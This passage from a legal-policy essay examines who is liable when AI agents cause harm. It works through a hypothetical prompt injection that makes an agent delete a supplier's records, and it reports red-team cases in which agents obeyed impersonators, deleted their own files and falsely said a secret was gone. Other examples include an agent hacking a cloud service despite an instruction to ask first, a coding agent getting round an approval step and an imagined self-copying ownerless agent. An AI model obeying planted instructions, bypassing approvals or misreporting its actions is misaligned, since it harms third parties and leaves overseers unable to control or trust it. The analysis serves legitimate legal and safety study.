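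What a cruelty law would forbid is also unclear. Shapira and colleagues titled one of their tests "Agent Harm", though they explicitly make no claims about the agents' inner experience. A broad prohibition could make such safety tests a crime. A ban on "unnecessary" suffering would allow them, as animal law allows licensed experiments, but somebody would have to decide which tests were necessary.

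In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), a title she later regretted, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that people should not build machines they would owe anything to. That is sensible advice if developers can tell which machines those are. If they can't, they may build one by accident, and under present law its owner could delete it or keep it running in distress without wronging anyone.

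## Where does attribution fail once agents act on delegated authority?

Suppose a small furniture maker has an AI agent keep its workshop stocked with timber at the lowest price. The agent runs on a large developer's model. It can't tell which suppliers have oak, so it pays $3 for help from a second company's stock-checking agent and passes on the login that a timber supplier gave the furniture maker. The stock-checking agent, which runs on the same model, looks for oak on a woodworking forum, where an attacker has planted an instruction for visiting agents to delete any records they can reach. The stock-checking agent uses the login to delete the supplier's orders and customer list from a rented server. The supplier spends $120,000 restoring the data and loses $280,000 in profit.

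The supplier has several possible claims, and each depends on a different link between the deletion and a person.

| Doctrine | Link the supplier needs | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency and contract | The purchasing agent's acts count as the furniture maker's | Yes for hiring the second agent. For the deletion, only if the supplier's terms make customers responsible for their logins |
| Vicarious liability | The agent committed a tort | No, because only a person can |
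| Rules for animals, slaves and ships | A court extends an old rule to software | Unlikely without legislation |
| Computer misuse statutes | A person intended the access or the damage | Not for any of the companies. Probably for the attacker |
| Negligence | Carelessness foreseeably caused a kind of loss that the law covers | Probably for the furniture maker, arguably for the developer. The lost profit is doubtful |
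| Product liability | A defective product damaged the supplier's property | Doubtful in the United States. No in the EU, where businesses can't claim |
| Trespass to chattels and conversion | Someone meant to interfere with the supplier's property | Not for any of the companies |

Negligence is the supplier's best claim. The furniture maker let its agent hand a login to a stranger's software, which a careful business would have prevented. The developer's liability is less certain. According to Legal IT Insider, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. But developers know that planted text can hijack their models. Nobody can fully prevent this, but the developer could still have made agents ask the user before sharing a login.

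### How much the supplier recovers

Suppose a court puts 50% of the fault on the furniture maker, 20% on the developer and 30% on the attacker, whom nobody ever finds. The furniture maker has $50,000. To keep the sums simple, assume that the developer can pay any amount, nobody is insured, there are no legal fees, and the second company took reasonable care. Assume the supplier did nothing wrong either, though in practice the defendants would ask why a customer's login could delete so much.

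If each defendant pays only its own share, the furniture maker owes $200,000 but can pay only $50,000. The developer pays $80,000, so the supplier recovers $130,000. Under joint and several liability, the supplier can collect the whole loss from any defendant, so the developer must cover whatever the furniture maker can't pay. Some states use rules that fall between these two.

| Rule | Furniture maker pays | Developer pays | Supplier recovers |
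|---|---|---|---|
| Separate shares, no lost profit | $50,000 | $24,000 | $74,000 |
| Separate shares | $50,000 | $80,000 | $130,000 |
| Developer owes up to twice its share | $50,000 | $160,000 | $210,000 |
| Developer also owes the attacker's share | $50,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Each owes the whole loss | $50,000 | $350,000 | $400,000 |

The "no lost profit" row applies if the court treats the deleted data as damaged property but awards nothing for the lost sales. The English judges in *Spartan Steel* likewise awarded nothing for the profit on batches the factory never started. If the court decides the data was not property, the supplier may recover nothing in negligence.

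The result therefore depends heavily on where the supplier sues. In California, each defendant is liable for the whole of a financial loss, and only liability for harm such as pain and distress is divided by share of fault, according to a chart by the law firm White and Williams. According to the same chart, Arkansas divides liability for property damage by share too. South Dakota limits the liability of a defendant with less than half the fault to twice its share, according to *Joint and Several Liability*, a list by the American Tort Reform Association, a campaign group. In England, each defendant is normally liable for the whole loss and can then claim a contribution from the others, which is worth little if they are insolvent.

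Kennedys' *The consequences of being even 1% liable* gives the usual argument for joint liability, that leaving an innocent person uncompensated is worse than overburdening a defendant who was slightly at fault. NAMIC's *Joint and several liability*, from a trade group for American insurers, calls the rule "neither fair nor rational" because it ignores degrees of fault. But percentages of fault measure blame, not causation. If the supplier would not have lost its records had the developer been careful, the developer caused the whole loss, and making it pay the full amount is not obviously unfair.

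Assigning the attacker a share of the fault raises a separate problem, because the other defendants' carelessness may consist of failing to guard against the attack. In *Santelli v. Rahmatullah*, reproduced on FindLaw, the owner of an Indianapolis motel hired a maintenance man without asking about his criminal record and gave him a master key card. The man walked off the job after two days, and the owner neither took the card back nor deactivated it. About a month after being hired, the man robbed and murdered a guest, James Santelli, though nobody proved that he used the card. A jury valued the loss at $2.07 million and put 97% of the fault on the murderer, 2% on the owner and 1% on Santelli, so the family's award was $41,400.

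The trial judge thought those percentages were against the weight of the evidence and ordered a new trial on them. The Indiana Supreme Court agreed, but held that the jury could assign fault to the murderer and that the owner did not have to pay the murderer's share. It declined to adopt the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* rule that someone who fails to protect a person from a specific intentional wrong also owes the wrongdoer's share. The Indiana Office of Court Services' *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013) lists Kansas, Florida and Tennessee among the states that don't let a careless defendant shift fault to a criminal it had a duty to guard against.

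A login that an agent can pass to strangers is much like a master key card that nobody deactivates. If the developer's fault was failing to guard against planted instructions, it would have to pay $200,000 under the Restatement rule instead of $80,000. Under Indiana's rule, if a jury blamed the attacker as heavily as the jury in *Santelli* did, the supplier could recover only 3% of its loss, or $12,000.

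The problem of defendants who can't pay predates AI agents. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian run over by a New York taxi alleged that its owner had split his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this alone did not make the owner personally liable. AI agents make the problem worse because they let a tiny business act on a scale that used to require many employees. The law's existing responses are joint liability and, for drivers, compulsory insurance. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* quotes the Commission's warning that victims of uninsured harm may get no help or may need publicly funded help.

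### When nobody intended or chose the act

The attacker intended to destroy the records and so had a guilty mind. If the stock-checking agent had instead deleted them by misjudging its task, nobody would have intended the harm. The gap in computer crime law would then leave the supplier without a claim under the hacking statutes, even if every company involved could pay damages.

Large companies posed a similar attribution problem long before AI. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The manslaughter prosecution of P&O European Ferries collapsed because the Crown could not show that any one senior person was guilty. In 2007 Parliament created an offence of corporate manslaughter, which depends on how badly senior managers organised the company's activities and doesn't require a guilty individual.

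That approach would suit AI agents better than the UK's offence of failing to prevent fraud, which took effect in September 2025. A large organisation commits this offence if an employee or other associate commits fraud for its benefit and it had no reasonable procedures to prevent this. If an AI agent misleads investors by itself, no such person has committed fraud, so the company hasn't committed the offence, however poor its procedures were.

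Autonomy contributes more to the problem that nobody chose the act. At a company without automation, some employee presses the button, even if nobody understands the consequences. Here, no human chose the forum, the stock-checking agent or the deletion. Under negligence law, a court can examine an earlier human choice instead, such as giving the purchasing agent a login it could share, but this fails if every earlier choice was reasonable. If the buyer were human, the supplier could still hold the furniture maker liable for the buyer's own carelessness. Software can't commit a tort, so the supplier has no such claim (the missing-tort problem).

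### Agents that engage other agents

Builders have long hired subcontractors, who hire others. Generally, an independent contractor is liable for its own carelessness, and the person who hired it is not. People in the chain protect themselves by checking one another's insurance and agreeing in advance who will bear which losses.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) compares AI agents to contractors. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He said he couldn't pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao argues that a user who sets the goal but not the means should not automatically be liable for the means, and that liability should fall on the company that let the agent make such commitments unchecked.

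Comparing the agent to a contractor helps Heyneman more than it helps the timber supplier. A victim can sue a careless contractor, but here the "contractor" is software, which can't be sued. Making the developer liable instead may be good policy, but it doesn't follow from the law on contractors, which makes them liable for their own work.

Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, suggest two other grounds for liability. A user who carelessly picks an unsuitable agent may be liable for negligent selection. If that agent then engages other agents, Gabison and Xian think negligent supervision is the better claim. They also point out that putting all the liability on the coordinating agent would give nobody a reason to improve the others. The furniture maker never saw the stock-checking agent, so it could supervise that agent only in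 advance, by limiting whom its own agent could hire and what its own agent could pass on.

The $3 contract is probably binding under the statutes on electronic contracts, even though no human read it. If its terms limit the second company's liability to the price of the service, the furniture maker can recover only $3 from that company. The supplier never agreed to those terms, so they don't limit its claim in tort. Subcontracts work the same way, but a builder would probably know that it had accepted a $3 limit.

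The two-week test by Shapira and colleagues provides some evidence on how harmful instructions pass between agents. It involved six agents, four running on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual computer and email account, and could talk to people and other agents on the chat service Discord. The researchers describe eleven cases of failure and five in which an attack did not work as they expected.

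The case closest to the timber supplier's involved an agent called Ash. A researcher who was not its owner persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the document. He added "holidays" with special rules, including an "Agents' Security Test Day" on which Ash emailed another agent to try to manipulate it into shutting down. He also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed people from the server when he asked it to enforce the list. Ash then sent the link to a third agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a way to influence that agent too.

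In another case, a researcher changed his display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash noticed the trick in the channel where they had been talking, because his account number hadn't changed. But when he opened a new private channel under the same name, Ash accepted him as the owner and deleted its own memory and instruction files on his orders. In a later test, a message from someone posing as the owner led Ash to email an accusation against an invented person to its whole contact list.

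Contact between agents can also stop an attack. An agent called Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, while another, Mira, complied. When they discussed the request, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was probing their systems, and they agreed on a more cautious policy. In a separate test, an agent refused to broadcast malicious instructions to other agents, even when the researcher hid the instructions in code or a picture.

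These cases show that a planted instruction can travel from one agent to another, but Shapira and colleagues did not try to measure how often this or other failures occur. Their agents shared one experimental setup and were often buggy, and humans prompted most of what they did. Nobody in the study had a contract with anyone else's agent or lost real money. Still, a court deciding whether the furniture maker's loss of control was foreseeable could reasonably consider these cases, at least for businesses that had heard of the study.

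### Proving which instruction caused the harm

Suppose the furniture maker blames the attacker's line for the deletion, and the second company blames the wording of the purchasing agent's request. The supplier doesn't have either agent's records. The Law Gazette reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that liability gaps may emerge over proving causation when autonomous systems make the decisions.

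Yao would make the log of the interaction the main evidence. A court would check whether a human had set an overall goal, whether a chain of steps connected that goal to the harmful act, whether the act was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent took a high-risk step without asking for confirmation. In the timber case, no sensible chain connects buying oak to deleting the supplier's orders. Yao would treat the deletion as a "frolic" by the agent, which ends the user's vicarious liability and leaves the developer strictly liable for a defective design. But the furniture maker was not vicariously liable in the first place, and the agent's frolic does not excuse the furniture maker's own carelessness with the login.

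Logs should often make AI agents easier to investigate than employees, who rarely write down every step. But several companies each hold part of the record. If the stock-checking agent saved only the forum's address and the attacker later removed the planted line, nobody may be able to prove what the agent read. An agent's own account can also be wrong. Ash disabled its email program to protect a secret and reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message in the online mailbox.

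Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, think human and machine contributions can become so entangled that nobody can separate them. For torts, they would impose strict or no-fault liability instead of trying to trace causes. Their proposal seems premature for the deletion, where a complete log would settle most of the dispute, but it is more persuasive for an agent that has learned from thousands of exchanges with its user over several years.

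Courts already have ways to deal with harm from several sources. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit his eye. He couldn't show which of them had fired it, so the Supreme Court of California held each hunter liable unless he could prove that the pellet wasn't his. The same reasoning would help the supplier if both companies had been careless, both agents had sent deletion commands, and the server had recorded only the shared login.

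Sometimes several parties each cause a small part of the harm. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker fell ill from breathing dust, and his employer was at fault for only some of it. The House of Lords held the employer liable because its share of the dust had materially contributed to the disease. Mishcon de Reya reports that the taskforce expanded its discussion of material contribution in the final version of its statement. The material contribution test could help the owner of a website that crashes under requests from a hundred companies' agents, though a judge might consider one company's 1% of the traffic too small to count. Gabison and Xian expect courts to fall back on joint and several liability when they can't separate what each company's agent did.

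If a company's log is missing, Yao would let a court assume the worst. A court did much the same in *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), after a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The judge told the jury to assume that the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them. Modern American rules are stricter about electronic records. A federal court can tell a jury to assume that lost data was unfavourable only if the party that lost it meant to keep it from the other side. That rule would not cover a developer that never recorded which pages its agents read, although a court might consider the lack of records careless in itself.

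### Agents without an owner

Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute, imagines an agent called Lucy that sets up a cryptocurrency wallet only it controls and copies itself to a rented server. Lopez says nobody has yet documented such a system, but that existing technology would allow one.

Someone may still be at fault for harm done by an agent that no longer has an owner. If a student carelessly released Lucy, the student remains liable for foreseeable harm even after losing control of it, as Robert Morris did with his program. The student may be hard to find, though. If the furniture maker's purchasing agent had belonged to nobody, the supplier would have lost the $50,000 that the furniture maker could pay. With separate shares, it would still recover $80,000 from the developer. But if Lucy runs on a free model that an anonymous group has modified, there may be no developer to sue.

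Companies can disappear too, but they leave a public record. In England, a court can restore a dissolved company to the register so that someone can sue it and claim on its old insurance. Courts can also act against people whose names they don't know. In 2010 Microsoft sued the unknown operators of Waledac, a network of infected computers that sent spam, and a federal court in Virginia ordered the shutdown of 277 internet domains they were using. An order to Lucy's hosting company could work the same way.

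Such an order would stop the harm but would not by itself compensate the people harmed. In Britain, a person injured by an untraced driver can claim from the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which motor insurers fund. Britain has no comparable fund for people harmed by untraced software.

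## What changes to the law have been proposed?

A fund for people harmed by untraced software would compensate some victims, but others can go uncompensated even when they know who was involved. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives an example. Alice asks her AI agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The agent needs her card details, which are in a document stored with a cloud company, Z, whose service is down for maintenance. Alice always tells the agent to ask her before any high-impact step. The agent recognises that hacking Z would be one, but Alice is asleep and the class may fill up, so it hacks Z without asking her. The hack prolongs Z's outage and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers become victims of identity theft.

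The paper summarises discussions among more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, some of whom work for AI companies. They thought everyone who built, supplied or used the agent might have taken reasonable care, in which case Z would have no claim in negligence for a $2 million loss.

### Liability without fault

Strict liability would let Z claim without proving carelessness. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful AI systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Its best argument is that victims can't see the design, training and safety decisions they would otherwise have to prove were careless. The institute adds that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies, which have little ability to test or fix a model.

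Z's loss is presumably too small to count as a catastrophe. A second model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would classify advanced models as products and allow joint and several liability along the supply chain, but Z would have to show that the model was defective.

In October 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance and compensation capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, did not take this up.

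The deployer of an AI system knows what it is for, but only the developer can retrain the model. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes copying the rules for nuclear power in cases of catastrophe, making the developer alone liable, up to a cap. A single defendant reduces legal costs, and a cap lets insurers know the most they could lose. The drawback is that a deployer who could have prevented the disaster would owe nothing.

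Strict liability still rewards a developer for investing in safeguards, because a careful developer has fewer accidents to pay for. Some of the Singapore group objected that it treats careful and careless developers the same, but that is true only after an accident. The group's concern about open-ended liability is more serious, because an agent on the internet can harm people its developer has never heard of. Members discussed capping the amount of liability, limiting strict liability to high-risk uses, or covering only victims one or two steps away from the agent. Z would be one step away, and a customer whose identity was stolen would perhaps be two.

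Insurance costs may be a stronger reason for caution. Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar at New York University, argues that expanding liability would make compensating injuries through insurance substantially more expensive, according to a summary of his work on the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* page. A liability insurer often has to pay for a dispute about what caused the loss. Z could avoid most of that expense by insuring its own servers, though the developer would then have less reason to prevent the hack.

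In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, suggests requiring insurance cover that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurers would then act as a safeguard, because nobody could train or release such a model until an insurer had agreed to a price. Insurance probably won't work without liability, as Weil and Arnold (2025) stress in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, because a company that can't be held liable has little to insure. Smaller accidents may not need a new scheme, because *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI loss seen so far.

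*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers making developers strictly liable under criminal law if their agents escape their control and endanger society. It compares such a developer to a factory whose chemicals leak into a river. Prosecutors would not have to prove intent, so the offence would fill the gap that the Hugging Face intrusion exposed. But it could also punish a developer that had taken every available precaution, which the AI Agent Accountability Act would not do.

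At least one proposal would reduce liability. An Illinois bill, which OpenAI backed in spring 2026, would protect developers from civil claims when people use their models to cause disasters, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026).

### When the loss is more than a company can pay

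Even strict liability deters too little if a disaster would cost more than the developer owns. Suppose a developer with $10 billion releases a model that has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. If p is the chance of the disaster, L the loss and A the developer's assets, then:

Expected harm = p × L = $1 billion a year

Expected payment = p × A = $10 million a year

A safeguard that halves the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year but save the developer only $5 million. If the safeguard costs $100 million a year, the developer has no financial reason to buy it. In the magazine Noema, Weil points out that once a loss is large enough to bankrupt the company, the company has no reason to care how much larger the loss gets.

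Weil proposes collecting the missing money earlier, by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals the same danger. He wants developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause, as he explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. Suppose the weakness that could lead to the disaster also causes a $100 million accident once every ten years on average. To make up the other $990 million a year, a court would have to award $9.9 billion in punitive damages after each accident. If the safeguard halved both risks, it would now save the developer about $500 million a year, so the developer would buy it.

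The example only just works, because compensation and punitive damages together use up the developer's entire $10 billion. If the smaller accidents happened once in 20 years, the punitive damages would have to be $19.8 billion, which the developer couldn't pay. Weil accepts that his scheme would not work very well where such accidents are rare. He also acknowledges that developers might learn to prevent the smaller accidents without doing much to prevent the disaster. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the smaller accident would also reduce the risk of disaster.

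American law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil says there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Legislators could change those rules, but not the constitutional limit on punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 99 times the compensation.

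In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout adds that courts would estimate the risk roughly and inconsistently, and that developers might find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety measures. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil replies that any programme to reduce AI risk depends, at least implicitly, on an estimate of that risk. He is right, but a jury has to settle on one number, while a regulator can revise its estimate every year.

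Trout would have the government charge developers a fee for each large training run and cover the losses that no insurer could. The government would base the fee on a regular survey of experts about the risk. To encourage honest answers, it would pay more for answers that turned out to be more common than the experts had predicted. Developers would pay the fee before anything went wrong, so it wouldn't matter that they couldn't afford to cover a disaster. But the experts may disagree widely. If their estimates of the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster ranged from one in 100,000 to one in 100, the expected yearly harm would range from $10 million to $10 billion.

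A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make leading AI companies cover any damages that another of them could not pay, with riskier companies paying more. This would give them a reason to care about one another's safety, but it would also make a careful company pay for harm caused by a reckless rival.

### Knowing whose agent it was

All these schemes except Trout's fee require someone to establish whose model caused the harm. Kolt describes proposals for agent identifiers, logs and real-time monitoring, including one that compares identifiers to business registrations. In 2017, the European Parliament similarly suggested giving each robot a registration number that would link it to a compensation fund.

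Engineers have started work on a way to check who is behind an AI agent. According to Lopez, the Linux Foundation launched a project called the Agent Name Service on 10 November 2026. It is meant to do for AI agents what the Domain Name System does for websites. That system, combined with security certificates, lets people check who is behind a site.

Registering AI agents is fairly cheap and would make most other rules easier to enforce. Criminals won't register their agents, just as some don't register their cars. The police can stop a car that has no number plate, but online, websites, banks and hosting companies would have to refuse unregistered agents. Registration would also make users traceable, and some of them, such as a journalist or someone with an embarrassing medical question, may have good reasons to avoid that.

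It is also unclear what should get a number. One task may involve several models and dozens of copies that disappear when the task ends. Yonathan Arbel and colleagues, in *How to Count AIs* (2026), distinguish between tying each action to a human and identifying the agent itself as something that persists over time. A link to a human is enough for most lawsuits, because the human or a company will pay. It would not help against Lucy, Lopez's imagined agent that no longer has an owner.

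### Duties for the software itself

After the Hugging Face intrusion, everyone soon knew whose agents were responsible, but it was still hard to find a person who had intended the break-in. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, aims to prevent such cases by having developers build agents that refuse to break a broad set of laws, even when their users order them to. It also proposes giving agents legal duties but no rights. If software could break a legal duty, the breach might count as the tort that vicarious liability requires, and companies could then be liable for what their agents do.

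In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) calls the wider field "legal alignment". He describes a startup whose agents scrape websites, study patents and write glowing forecasts for investors, all without human oversight. Any of these tasks could break the law. AI safety statutes in California and New York already refer to model conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

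A law-following agent would not have hacked Z, and preventing the harm is better than arguing about who should pay for it. But the law is often uncertain. The two courts in *Amazon v. Perplexity* disagreed about whether Perplexity was probably breaking the law, so it is hard to say what a law-following shopping agent should have done in the months between their rulings. Kolt also warns that legislators and judges did not develop existing law with superintelligent agents in mind. And an agent told to follow the law might not do so, just as Alice's agent ignored clear instructions to ask first.

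Mukherjee and Chang propose "operational agency", a way of using an agent's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. A court would treat the agent's pursuit of a goal as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. The court would then map how each developer, deployer and user had influenced the agent, and divide responsibility among them. Alice had told the agent to ask first, but nothing in its design made it do so, so the court would probably put most of the blame on the companies.

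Judges could use this method within existing law without treating the agent as a person. It works best for questions of care, because a missing safeguard can usually be traced to somebody's decision, but it works badly for questions of intent. Alice's agent was trying to get into Z's servers but no human was, and mapping who influenced the agent doesn't change that. The Singapore paper also warns that an agent's written reasoning may not accurately explain why it acted.

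### Making the agent a person

Making an AI agent a legal person would allow the law to treat it as the wrongdoer. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider, in the long run, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, arguing among other things that it was based on an overestimate of what robots could do. An expert group advising the Commission concluded in 2019 that legal personality was unnecessary, because existing people and organizations could be held responsible for the harm. It suggested that a business using an autonomous system in place of a human helper should be liable for the system as it would be for the helper. By 2020 the Parliament had also decided that AI systems did not need legal personality.

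Many critics fear that companies would use such a legal person to avoid liability. Suppose Alice's agent were a legal person with $50,000, and the law made it alone responsible for Z's $2 million loss. Z would recover $50,000, and the companies that built the agent would pay nothing. A capped fund like the Roman peculium has the same weakness.

Legislators could prevent this by requiring each agent to hold enough capital, but if a million agents each held $2 million, that would tie up $2 trillion. Insurance would be far cheaper. If one agent in 10,000 causes a $2 million loss each year, the expected cost is $200 per agent per year. However, legislators could require the same insurance from the company that runs the agent, so it is hard to see what legal personality would add. It might help with an agent that no company runs, though somebody would still have to make that agent buy insurance.

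Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein give a different reason for granting AI rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that humans and a very capable future system with conflicting goals would each have a reason to attack first, because neither could trust the other to hold back. Rights to make contracts, own property and sue for torts would let the two sides trade, which would give both something to lose by attacking. For example, if a successful attack would gain the system 50 units of value once and trade would gain it 10 a year, trade would be worth more after five years. The argument depends on humans continuing to have something the system has reason to buy. A system that can do everything more cheaply by itself may no longer have a reason to trade, and by then it could own a great deal.

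Alexander and colleagues ask what kind of person a suitably advanced future system might be. Companies are "fictional" persons, which the law creates. Humans have "legal identity": the law recognises them as persons because of what they are, and they have basic rights such as due process and freedom from slavery. Legal identity would therefore give an AI system more than a company has, although the phrase may sound like a modest alternative to personality. It would also be difficult to apply to software that people copy and delete all the time. If every copy had a right to life, closing a program could be a crime. A lesser status than personality would look more like O'Keefe's, with duties and no rights.

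Idaho's statute of 2022 and Utah's of 2024 rule out legal personality for AI. A company might offer a way around these bans, because it is a legal person even if software runs it. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, has argued that American law already lets someone set up a limited liability company, put software in charge of it and then withdraw. Other scholars dispute this reading of the law.

### Official bodies and the courts

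The European Commission went furthest towards a general law on carelessness involving AI. The AI Liability Directive it proposed in 2022 would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's carelessness caused what the system did. Z would still have had to show that somebody was careless, but might not have had to explain how the carelessness led the agent to hack. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Directive 2024/2853 on defective products contains similar rules on evidence, but businesses like Z can't use them.

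Singapore's paper makes no policy recommendations. Most of the group thought that contract and negligence could, with some adaptation, deal with many cases. They were more worried about the cost of proving a claim and about consumers whose contracts leave them with most of the risk. They suggested studying simpler procedures for consumer disputes and presumptions that would help victims prove their claims, and left the question of insurance for later.

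Some members thought negligence law could handle even Alice's agent. They reasoned that everyone knows agents sometimes behave unexpectedly, so anyone who builds or uses one can foresee that something unexpected will happen. They had heard of a real coding agent that needed its head of engineering to approve a change, couldn't reach him because he was off work, and found a way around the approval. After enough incidents like that, a court could reasonably call a hack like the one on Z foreseeable. But if the argument covers every kind of harm, foreseeability would no longer limit anyone's liability.

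In the United States, the American Law Institute announced a project on civil liability for AI in *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). There are too few cases about AI for a Restatement, so the project applies existing principles to new facts. Geistfeld, who leads it with Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale, described the draft in Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026). The draft's first principle is that ordinary tort law applies to AI, and its second is that anyone who distributes a model must take reasonable care. About 60 advisers, including lawyers from the leading AI companies, comment on the drafts.

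The project covers only physical injury and property damage, so it may do little for Z, whose losses are mostly financial. Geistfeld expects the whole project to take "easily a decade", though he thinks judges will cite the drafts before then.

Others would let the courts develop most of the law. Solicitors Journal points out that railways helped to shape the modern rules on foreseeability and reasonable care, and that mass production led to product liability. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis for governing the most advanced models, partly because it is flexible. Judges also have the advantage of ruling on accidents that have happened, while legislators have to guess at future ones. An article in Lawfare argues that regulation would be better than tort law if only one were available, but that tort law is a useful way to fill the gap until legislators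 act.

Weil's main objection to waiting for the courts is that they can't announce a rule until somebody brings a case. With a statute, developers could know in advance that they will have to pay, whereas a judgment may come years after they release the model.
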